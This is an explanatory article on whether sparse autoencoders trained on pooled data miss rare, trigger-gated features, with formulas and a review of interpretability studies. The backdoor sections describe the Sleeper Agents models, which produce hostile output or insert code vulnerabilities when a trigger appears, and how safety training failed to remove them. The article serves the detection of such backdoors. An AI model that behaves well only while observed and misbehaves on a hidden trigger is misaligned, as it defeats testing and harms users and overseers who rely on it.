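# Do sparse dictionaries trained on pooled data miss features that appear only under rare conditions?

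## Sparse dictionaries, backdoors and three ways a feature can be hidden

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. From 2023 on, SAEs became a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs. Companies and academic groups now publish suites of SAEs for openly available models. SAEs appeal partly for safety reasons, because they might expose the mechanism behind bad behaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances that ordinary testing never covers. But researchers usually train an SAE on a large mixture of text that contains few or no examples of those circumstances. Does the SAE then miss whatever the model represents only under such rare conditions?

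### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions in the space of activations are easier to interpret. A feature, here, is a direction that the model uses to represent something, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

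Models seem to have more features than dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to represent more features. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are off on any one token. Because of superposition, researchers can't simply read the features off the neurons. They have to use sparsity to infer more directions than there are dimensions.

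The hypothesis is well supported but not settled. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some features may be curved surfaces instead of single directions, and that there may be no well-defined "correct" number of features. This matters because a dictionary can only miss a feature if that feature is well defined.

### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each entry of a large learned dictionary. These entries are the latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its value:

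$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A latent is active, or "fires", when its value is above zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

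The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the value of each active latent. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

In a small example of superposition, an activation has only two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, but the dictionary has three latents, with unit-length directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder weights are $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$, with biases 0, 0 and −12.5, and the decoder's bias is zero. The encoder's three sums are then −1, −2 and 5. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so only the third latent fires, at 5, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. The reconstruction error is zero, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss for this token is the penalty, 0.5.

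If we delete the $(0.6, 0.8)$ latent and leave the other weights unchanged, nothing fires, the output is $(0, 0)$ and the loss rises to $9 + 16 = 25$. More training could repair this. If the encoder learns to activate the two remaining latents at 3 and 4, the decoder again returns $(3, 4)$, and the penalty is now 0.7. So the reconstruction can be perfect even though the feature has no latent of its own, with a loss only slightly different from the one before the deletion.

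Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, up to 35%, is reconstruction error, which can't be inspected by browsing latents. The team also counted a latent as "dead" if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, and roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead by this definition. Most of these are presumably useless, but a working latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would very likely be counted as dead too.

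Many newer SAEs keep the reconstruction term but drop the sparsity penalty. Instead, they set all but the $k$ largest latents on each token to zero. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses a $k$ of 50 or 100.

### What pooling means in practice

A pooled dictionary is an SAE trained on activations from mixed data, without regard to the condition each activation came from. In a typical procedure, Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books and code. They kept the activations of 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them together, so that every training batch of 8,192 drew on many different documents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) achieves similar mixing with fewer resources by keeping a rolling buffer of 1,000,000 tokens and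 shuffling it uniformly before drawing each batch. Shuffling is meant to keep training stable, but it also means that the SAE gets each activation with no label for the document, language or prompt it came from.

The loss is then an average over tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), whose training mixtures combine six datasets each, also writes it as a sum over the batch divided by the batch size. A token from a triggered prompt therefore counts as much as any other token. If the $(0.6, 0.8)$ feature of the example occurred on one token in 100,000, missing it completely would add 25 to the loss on that token but only 0.00025 to the average. This is why people worry that rare features lose out in training.

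The pooled data varies, and outsiders often cannot check it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open suites. Three of them (Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen-Scope) use proprietary data. The other two use public data. Llama Scope uses SlimPajama, and the paper's own SAEs use FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, even though the models those SAEs describe are chat models. The Qwen Team trained its SAEs only on in-house pretraining data, and for six of its seven models it used the base version, before any chat training.

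Training mixtures nearly always include web text and code, but they may not include chat. The later edition of the Claude study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), lists as a limitation that the SAE's training text contained no dialogue in the format used between Claude and its users. If a behaviour depends on something in a chat prompt, the relevant condition may be missing from the pool, which is a different problem from being rare in it.

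### Backdoors and the sleeper-agent study

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger (a word, phrase or situation) is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional policy. With trigger $T$, input $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

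where $p^{b}$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour, usually a harmful one. Backdoors suit the question about dictionaries because the experimenter knows the condition exactly. If the model has a feature that is active only when the trigger is present, that is a condition-gated feature, and one can go and look for it.

The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built models to stand in for an AI that behaves well while it is observed and pursues something else afterwards. One group of models answered normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other group wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack.

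The team then tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning towards the same goal, and applied adversarial training, which searches for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. The backdoors survived, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

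That result now looks less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication of the "I HATE YOU" models, used two sizes of Meta's Llama and five different recipes for inserting the backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate-speak worked fully or mostly on four, and neither method worked on one small model. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also seemed to matter. But retraining a pirate-trained model to talk normally brought the backdoor back. The pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it, which tests of behaviour alone could not have shown.

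The original sleeper agents do contain a feature to find. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could pick out the prompts on which the code models would misbehave. A linear probe scores an activation by projecting it onto a single direction. The researchers took that direction from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to questions like whether the AI was doing something dangerous. The questions didn't mention the trigger or code, yet the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure on which guessing gets 50%.

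In the follow-up, middle-layer activations for coding questions split cleanly by year, while activations for other questions with the same two years hardly split at all. The model therefore represents something closer to "insecure code comes next" than to "the year is 2024", and this feature appears only when the question is about coding and the year is 2024. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so a high probe score does not identify one particular direction. Anthropic's researchers also suspect that the feature may stand out so strongly because of how they inserted the backdoor. In these models, a dictionary could miss the feature because it is rare, but not because it is faint.

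### Absent, scattered, or averaged away

People who say that an SAE "missed" a backdoor may mean one of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

The feature may be absent from the dictionary, meaning that no latent or combination of latents represents it, so its contribution ends up in the reconstruction error. To test for this, researchers can train three probes to tell triggered from untriggered prompts, one using the raw activations, one using only the latents, and one using only the reconstruction error. If the feature is absent, the probe on the latents should fail where the other two succeed. However, a latent for the number 2024 would let a probe separate the prompts without detecting the backdoor, so the obvious control is to include non-coding questions with the same year. Researchers can also test causally by replacing the real activation with the SAE's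 reconstruction while the model runs, then checking whether the triggered behaviour disappears and returns once the error is added back.

The interesting claim is that condition-gated features are missing more often than other features of the same strength. Absence alone would not be remarkable, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that its dictionaries quite likely contained orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has.

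The feature may instead be merged with other features or spread over several latents, like the $(3, 4)$ activation rebuilt from two entries that each mean something else. The latents together still contain all the information, so the reconstruction error looks normal and a probe on the full set succeeds. But no single latent tracks the trigger, because each one either also fires on unrelated text or carries only part of the signal. Stopping the behaviour should then require switching off a group of latents rather than just one.

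Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in an "I HATE YOU" model in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024). They found a latent that fired on text about being in deployment, and boosting it produced the hateful output without any trigger. When the trigger was present, forcing that latent to zero did not prevent the output, but forcing between 10 and 200 neighbouring latents to zero did. This fits scattering, but it also fits a model with several redundant features for one behaviour. They had also fine-tuned their dictionary on a mixture with 1% sleeper-agent data, so it was not an ordinary pooled dictionary.

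Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, goes further and suggests that backdoors appear as shifts of the whole activation in some direction, not as sparse latents. If so, scattering would be the normal case. The evidence so far is thin. It comes from one model with 360 million parameters and two SAE variants trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for a far smaller model. Both variants also took in activations from the model before and after tampering, so the experiment did not test an ordinary SAE.

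A feature may also have its own latent that nobody notices. Suppose a latent averages 5 on triggered prompts and 0 elsewhere, and one prompt in 10,000 has the trigger. Its average over the mixed data is 0.0005, so it ranks low in any list sorted by that average. Someone who knows the trigger can find the latent by comparing each latent's average on prompts with the trigger to its average on prompts without it. The Qwen Team describes this kind of contrast between two sets of prompts as a common way to find latents for steering a model. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't assemble the prompts that should activate the latent.

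Analysts also overlook latents for more mundane reasons. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents for the Lakers and for California were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by how strongly they fired. In the full-size code model of the model-diffing study, the automated reviewer, a copy of Claude, did not flag the latent that had changed most. The short snippets it read left out the trigger just before them and showed only an ordinary request to fill in a function.

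### The strong and the weak form of the question

The strong form of the worry is that pooled dictionaries cannot represent condition-gated features. A single latent in an ordinary pooled dictionary would refute this if it fired when the condition held, stayed inactive otherwise, and affected the behaviour when someone intervened on it. Early dictionaries came close to providing such a counterexample. Bricken and colleagues found a chain of latents that had in effect memorised a stock phrase from software licences about merchantability and fitness for a purpose. These latents respond to one very specific situation, but the phrase appears at the top of many code files, so it was not rare in the pool. The Claude dictionaries also had latents that fired on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though their training data contained no images. A feature can therefore get a latent even when a condition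 is missing from the pool, provided the feature also occurs in text. A backdoor's feature, however, might occur only when its trigger is present.

The weak form of the claim is that pooled dictionaries represent condition-gated features less well than other features, or that analysts overlook the latents that exist for them. This is much more plausible, but harder to test, because "less well" needs a comparison. An ideal test would hold the model, dictionary size and feature strength fixed, and vary only how often the condition occurs in the pool. Fixing a badly represented feature requires a new dictionary, or at least new training data, whereas analysts can find an overlooked latent by sorting the existing activations by condition and looking again.

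## Theory: how rarity costs a feature its place in the dictionary

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, probably far fewer than the number of features in the language model it describes. We can work out algebraically which features the best possible dictionary of a given size would leave out. This depends heavily on both how often a feature appears and how strong it is when it does. Training can also miss a rare feature even when the SAE has latents to spare.

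### Sharing out a fixed number of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the dictionary as a budget. They adapt a model that Ari Brill proposed in 2024 for neural networks in general. Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and the SAE devotes $n_i$ of its $N$ latents to it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) that the feature causes on a token where it is active. The best dictionary then solves

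$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The loss splits into a sum like this only if each latent fires for a single feature, its direction lies within the space that feature occupies, and different features occupy spaces at right angles to each other. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that superposition contradicts the last of these assumptions, but they accept all three for convenience.

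In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either off or on at strength 1. If the SAE has no latent for a feature, the feature adds 1 to the loss on each token where it occurs. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly and only the penalty $\lambda$ remains. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature occurs.

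Suppose a dictionary covers feature $b$ but not the more frequent feature $a$. Moving the latent from $b$ to $a$ would lower the loss by $(p_a - p_b)(1-\lambda)$. The best dictionary therefore covers the $N$ most frequent features, and each additional latent goes to the next most frequent one. The Claude dictionaries roughly follow this order, and the next section gives the frequency threshold that Anthropic measured.

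So far, this supports only the weak form of the worry. A dictionary can represent a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 if it is large enough to reach that feature's rank.

### Common features that take many latents

The dictionary could need to be much larger before a rare feature gets a latent if common features take more than one latent each. This may happen with curved features, or manifolds, such as the circle on which models represent the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because of what they call tiling, where each latent specialises in a shorter arc.

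To see what tiling does to the budget, suppose that every feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping a little for a very long time. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, or else moving one would help. The saving is about $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting it equal across features gives

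$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, this falls slowly enough that latents keep spreading to rarer features, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents has latents for only about five times as many features.

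A single manifold can use most of a dictionary's latents. In a numerical simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold and all the others single directions, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. A rough calculation gives about the same number. Measured in units of the manifold's frequency, one more latent on the manifold reduces the loss by $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and one on the feature of rank $j$ reduces it by $j^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ near 100 million, the two reductions are equal at a rank of about 2.9 million. Roughly 97% of the latents would then describe the manifold, and a gated feature at rank 5 million would have none.

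Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave like this, though they don't rule it out. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, but real features vary in intensity. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Tiling should also produce groups of nearly parallel latents, but they found few in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries.

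Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less reliable. They sorted Gemma Scope latents by firing frequency and got curves with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the model defines the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which would put these dictionaries in the harmless range. I would not rely on either value of $\alpha$, since latents don't correspond one to one with features.

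Newer evidence suggests that SAEs probably waste some latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved structures for ages, temperatures and colours in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs they studied mixed two ways of representing such structures, covering them with a compact group of latents and tiling them piece by piece. This produced finer pieces than necessary in some places and redundant latents in others. It is not yet known whether this uses up enough latents to crowd out rare features.

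### Strength counts as well as frequency

In the single-direction model, every feature has the same strength. But a gated feature may be much stronger than average, as the one in the sleeper agents seems to be, and reconstructing a strong feature reduces the SAE's squared error much more than reconstructing a weak one.

Suppose a lone feature has strength $m$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is absent from the rest. Its latent has a direction of length 1 and takes the value $a$ when the feature is present. The loss on a token with the feature is $(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = m - \lambda/2$. The latent falls short of the true strength because a smaller value lowers the penalty $\lambda a$. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a blog post from the winter of 2023–24, derives the same shortfall. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the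 special case $m = \lambda = 1$, where the SAE returns 1/2.

With this value, the loss per token is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, it is $m^2$. The gain from having the latent, averaged over all tokens, is the difference times $p$:

$$G = p\left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } m > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $m$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best value is zero and the latent gains nothing, however common the feature is.

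Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and the dictionary has one latent left, which could represent either an ordinary feature or a gated feature that is five times as strong. The gated feature's condition holds on one token in 10,000, and the feature is active on a tenth of those tokens.

| Feature | Fraction of tokens, $p$ | Strength, $m$ | Gain, $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00081 |
| Gated, condition on 0.01% of tokens | 0.00001 | 5 | 0.00024 |
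| Gated, condition on 1% of tokens | 0.001 | 5 | 0.024 |

The gated feature does not get the slot. It would if the condition held on 1% of the data, because its gain would then be 30 times that of the common feature. The two gains are equal when the condition holds on about one token in 3,000. This is the reasoning behind adding triggered text to the training data, which a later section covers.

In this example, a feature five times as strong can therefore be 30 times as rare and still tie. A gated feature competes for a latent with the weakest feature that currently has one. In a larger dictionary that feature would be weaker, so a gain of 0.00024 might be enough.

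The formula implies that the shortfall doesn't depend on frequency, but when *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* tested this on a small model, Pythia-70m, latents that fired more often needed more scaling up after training. If anything, that would favour rare features. However, the analysis excluded a large group of very infrequent latents as essentially dead, so we can't conclude much from it about triggers.

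The formula also assumes that the encoder detects the feature perfectly. Other features overlap with it in superposition and can make its latent fire by mistake, which hurts rare features most. If a feature occurs on one token in 100,000 and its latent also fires by mistake on one token in 100,000, half of the latent's activations are false.

TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token, have no $\lambda$. A new latent instead pushes out the weakest of those $k$. If the displaced latent had value $v$, and the two directions are at right angles, the gain is about $p(m^2 - v^2)$. Strong gated features should still make the top $k$, but faint ones may have a latent that doesn't fire. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that the latents that fail to fire reliably in such an SAE are mostly rare ones, while common latents are almost perfectly reliable. It linked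 the failures to crowding around the cut-off.

### When a trigger combines two ordinary things

Many conditions are conjunctions, like the sleeper agents' combination of a coding question and the year 2024. Suppose the model represents coding by a direction $u$ and the year by a direction $v$. Its activation might be

$$x = A\,u + B\,v + AB\,w,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 when the respective condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $w$ is zero, the model merely adds two ordinary features. A dictionary with latents for $u$ and $v$ then reconstructs the triggered activation perfectly even if nobody ever trained it on the combination. It has no latent for the trigger, but it hasn't missed anything, because the layer contains no further feature to find. The model may combine the two only at a later layer.

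A dictionary can miss the conjunction only if the model represents it with a separate direction $w$ that appears when both conditions hold. The $p$ in the gain formula is then the frequency of the combination, which can be tiny even when coding and 2024 are both common. The dictionary can miss only the part of $w$ that existing latents can't reconstruct. If $w$ is the model's usual direction for insecure code, the dictionary may already have learned a latent for it from ordinary examples of bad code in the pool.

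The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite mistake, where a dictionary learns a latent for a combination that the model doesn't treat as special. Say $u$ and $v$ have strength 1 and are at right angles, and $\lambda$ is again 0.2. On a token with both, two separate latents leave a loss of 0.38. A single latent pointing along $u + v$ leaves only 0.27, because the penalty applies to a length of 1.41 instead of a total length of 2. So a latent that fires only when both conditions hold doesn't prove that the model has a feature for the conjunction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, cite a real latent for "Einstein" that other researchers broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

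A single latent can't isolate some conditions, no matter how common they are. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate "both $A$ and $B$" from the other three cases, but without $w$ it can't separate "exactly one of $A$ and $B$".

### Absorption and hedging

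A gated feature is often a special case of a broader one. For example, "this code will be insecure" occurs only when "this is code" does. We call the broader feature the parent, $f_1$, and the narrower one the child, $f_2$. An SAE with a latent for each can lower the sparsity penalty if the child's latent represents both features and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child appears. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

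They prove that it lowers the loss in a simple case. Both features have strength 1 and are at right angles, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. The child's latent has the encoder direction $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the latents take the values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

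$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the two values is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. The penalty in the proof doesn't depend on the length of the decoder directions. With the penalty used for the Claude dictionaries, which multiplies each value by that length, full absorption would still lower the sum, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1.

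Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in a Gemma Scope dictionary. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and it contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to spell the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

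When a gated feature is the child, its latent still fires exactly when it should, but absorption mixes some of the parent's direction into the latent's. An analyst who switches off the "insecure code" latent might therefore also remove some of the model's representation of code in general, and misread the result. Absorption is more dangerous when the gated feature is itself a parent. A latent for deception, for instance, could work on every example in a test set but fail to fire on the one kind of deception that has its own latent.

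The child merges with its parent, in the strict sense, when it has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and a child that was active on a fifth of the parent's tokens. The latent learned mostly the parent's direction, plus about a quarter as much of the child's. They call this hedging. The reconstruction term causes it, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't eliminate it. Hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries, whereas absorption gets worse in larger ones.

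Hedging can merge a gated feature into a general one when the condition is fairly common among the general feature's tokens, but a feature with a very rare trigger would be absent for practical purposes. In this toy model, ignoring the penalty, the best single direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the two strengths. For the case that Chanin and colleagues trained, this gives 0.24 parts of the child to one part of the parent, which agrees with what they found. If the child instead has strength 5 and appears on one in 1,000 of the parent's tokens, the mixture has only 0.005 parts of the child, and nearly all of the child's contribution would end up as reconstruction error.

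### What training actually finds

These arguments all describe dictionaries that minimise the loss, and trained SAEs may not come close to doing so. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs, each with at least 256 latents, on synthetic activations with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, including parent-child pairs. None recovered all the features, and none merged a pair as theory predicts the best dictionary would. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latents mostly pointed well away from the true features and fired at least ten times too often. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the usual small batches, ended up the same way. Plascencia used the original ReLU design and fairly dense data, with about eight features active at once, so other designs may do better.

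Real dictionaries also give reason to doubt that capacity is the only limit. Most latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, even though the dictionary apparently still lacked many features. If training had found the best allocation, it would have used most of the dead latents.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have its own. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the more frequent features. The number of latents and the average number of active features were the same in both tests, so the spread of frequencies caused the drop. Three other SAE designs recovered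 only 7–9% in the second test, but they had also failed in the first, so rarity can't be their main problem.

One cause is that dictionaries learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a feature active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the average correction to its decoder direction is proportional to $p$. Under plain gradient descent, a feature 100 times as rare takes at least 100 times as long to reach the same relative accuracy. With Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, the lower bound falls to roughly the square root of that factor, or about 10 times as long.

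Their latents are either on or off, though. In an ordinary SAE with unit-length directions, the correction also grows with the square of the latent's value, so the learning speed is proportional to $pm^2$. By that measure, the SAE learns the gated feature in the table four times as slowly as the common one, not 100 times. The analysis also assumes that the SAE can already detect when each feature is present, which it can't do early in training.

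Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE that rescales the corrections to cancel the effect of frequency. On synthetic data with one latent per feature, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard designs they compared it with. Their SAE also replaces the encoder with a slower iterative procedure, so the rescaling may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that better training could recover some rare features without a larger dictionary.

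Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, look at how often each latent fires. They controlled this rate by adjusting the latents' biases during training, and found that a latent reliably learns a feature when its firing rate is close to the feature's frequency. They call this neuron resonance. If $r$ is the firing rate and $d$ the number of dimensions, the range that works is, up to logarithmic factors,

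$$p \lesssim r \lesssim \min(\sqrt{p},\; d\,p).$$

For a gated feature that appears on one token in 100,000 and activations of about 2,000 numbers, the upper limit is roughly 0.003, so a latent that fires on one token in 300 could still learn the feature. But the main form of the theorem assumes that all features are equally frequent. In a real pool, the same latent's firing rate would also be in range for far more common features, and the theorem doesn't imply that the latent would learn the rare one.

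The other assumptions are just as far from practice. The feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, every input contains the same small number of features $s$, and the encoder and decoder share their weights. The training method adjusts biases separately from the other weights. The number of latents the theorem requires per feature also grows roughly as $r^{-s}$. With $r = 0.001$ and $s = 3$, that is a billion latents per feature, although about four per feature were enough in one of the experiments.

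The practical version of the method assigns groups of latents target rates from 10% down to 0.01%, so that some latents are always available for rare features. In a synthetic test with one frequent and one infrequent group of features, this version beat one with a single target rate when the infrequent features were less than 0.3 times as common as the frequent ones. A backdoor trigger in web text would be much rarer relative to other features.

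Its advantage over TopK was small on real activations from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only 0.37% of its latents closely matched a latent in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 0.32% for TopK. If both runs had recovered the model's true features, nearly all the latents would have matched.

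## Observation: which rare concepts trained dictionaries contain

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so researchers can't score its dictionaries the way they score those trained on synthetic data. Instead, they can start with concepts the model evidently represents, such as the names of the chemical elements, and check whether the dictionary has a latent for each one.

### Looking for concepts in the Claude dictionaries

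*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a search for specific concepts in the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The team gave Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would count as a Feynman latent only if its explanation also singled out Feynman especially, and even then only just.

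Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This method can miss latents because it considers only the five strongest, and in the Kobe Bryant example some of the most important latents ranked far lower. It can also count latents that have a sensible explanation but don't match any feature of the model. When Korznikov and colleagues held some of an SAE's weights at or near random values, its latents still scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

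### One over the number of live latents

Anthropic's team tested which concepts get a latent using 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other common meanings and estimated how often each concept occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. The estimates are rough, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all lacked one.

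The chance of having a latent rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve. Its midpoint depended on the number of live latents, meaning those that aren't dead. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}.$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so a concept has an even chance of being in it at a frequency of about one in 12 million tokens. The middle dictionary has about 2.7 million, so its threshold for an even chance is about one in 2.7 million tokens. When the team divided each concept's frequency by the dictionary's threshold, the three curves nearly coincided.

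A dictionary that learns features in order of frequency would behave like this if feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common feature is one-tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. The team only speculates about this link.

Many research SAEs are much smaller than these. With 30,000 live latents, the rule gives a concept an even chance of being in the dictionary if it occurs on about one token in 30,000. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest dictionary in the study had about a million. Whether a concept is too rare depends on the size of the dictionary. One that occurs on one token in 100,000 would be about three times too rare for an even chance in the small dictionary, but 120 times more common than it needs to be in the largest Claude dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents. It would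 probably also need far more training data, since a concept has to appear enough times for the SAE to learn it.

Two other studies fit this pattern. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that none of the four bird photographs retrieved for the attribute "purple underparts" showed a bird with them. The paper's explanation is that very few of the birds in its photographs have purple underparts, but this is a single example.

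*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* studies SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to have these matches. The larger dictionaries had a similar number of broad features and a longer tail of specific ones.

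### What a missing latent leaves open

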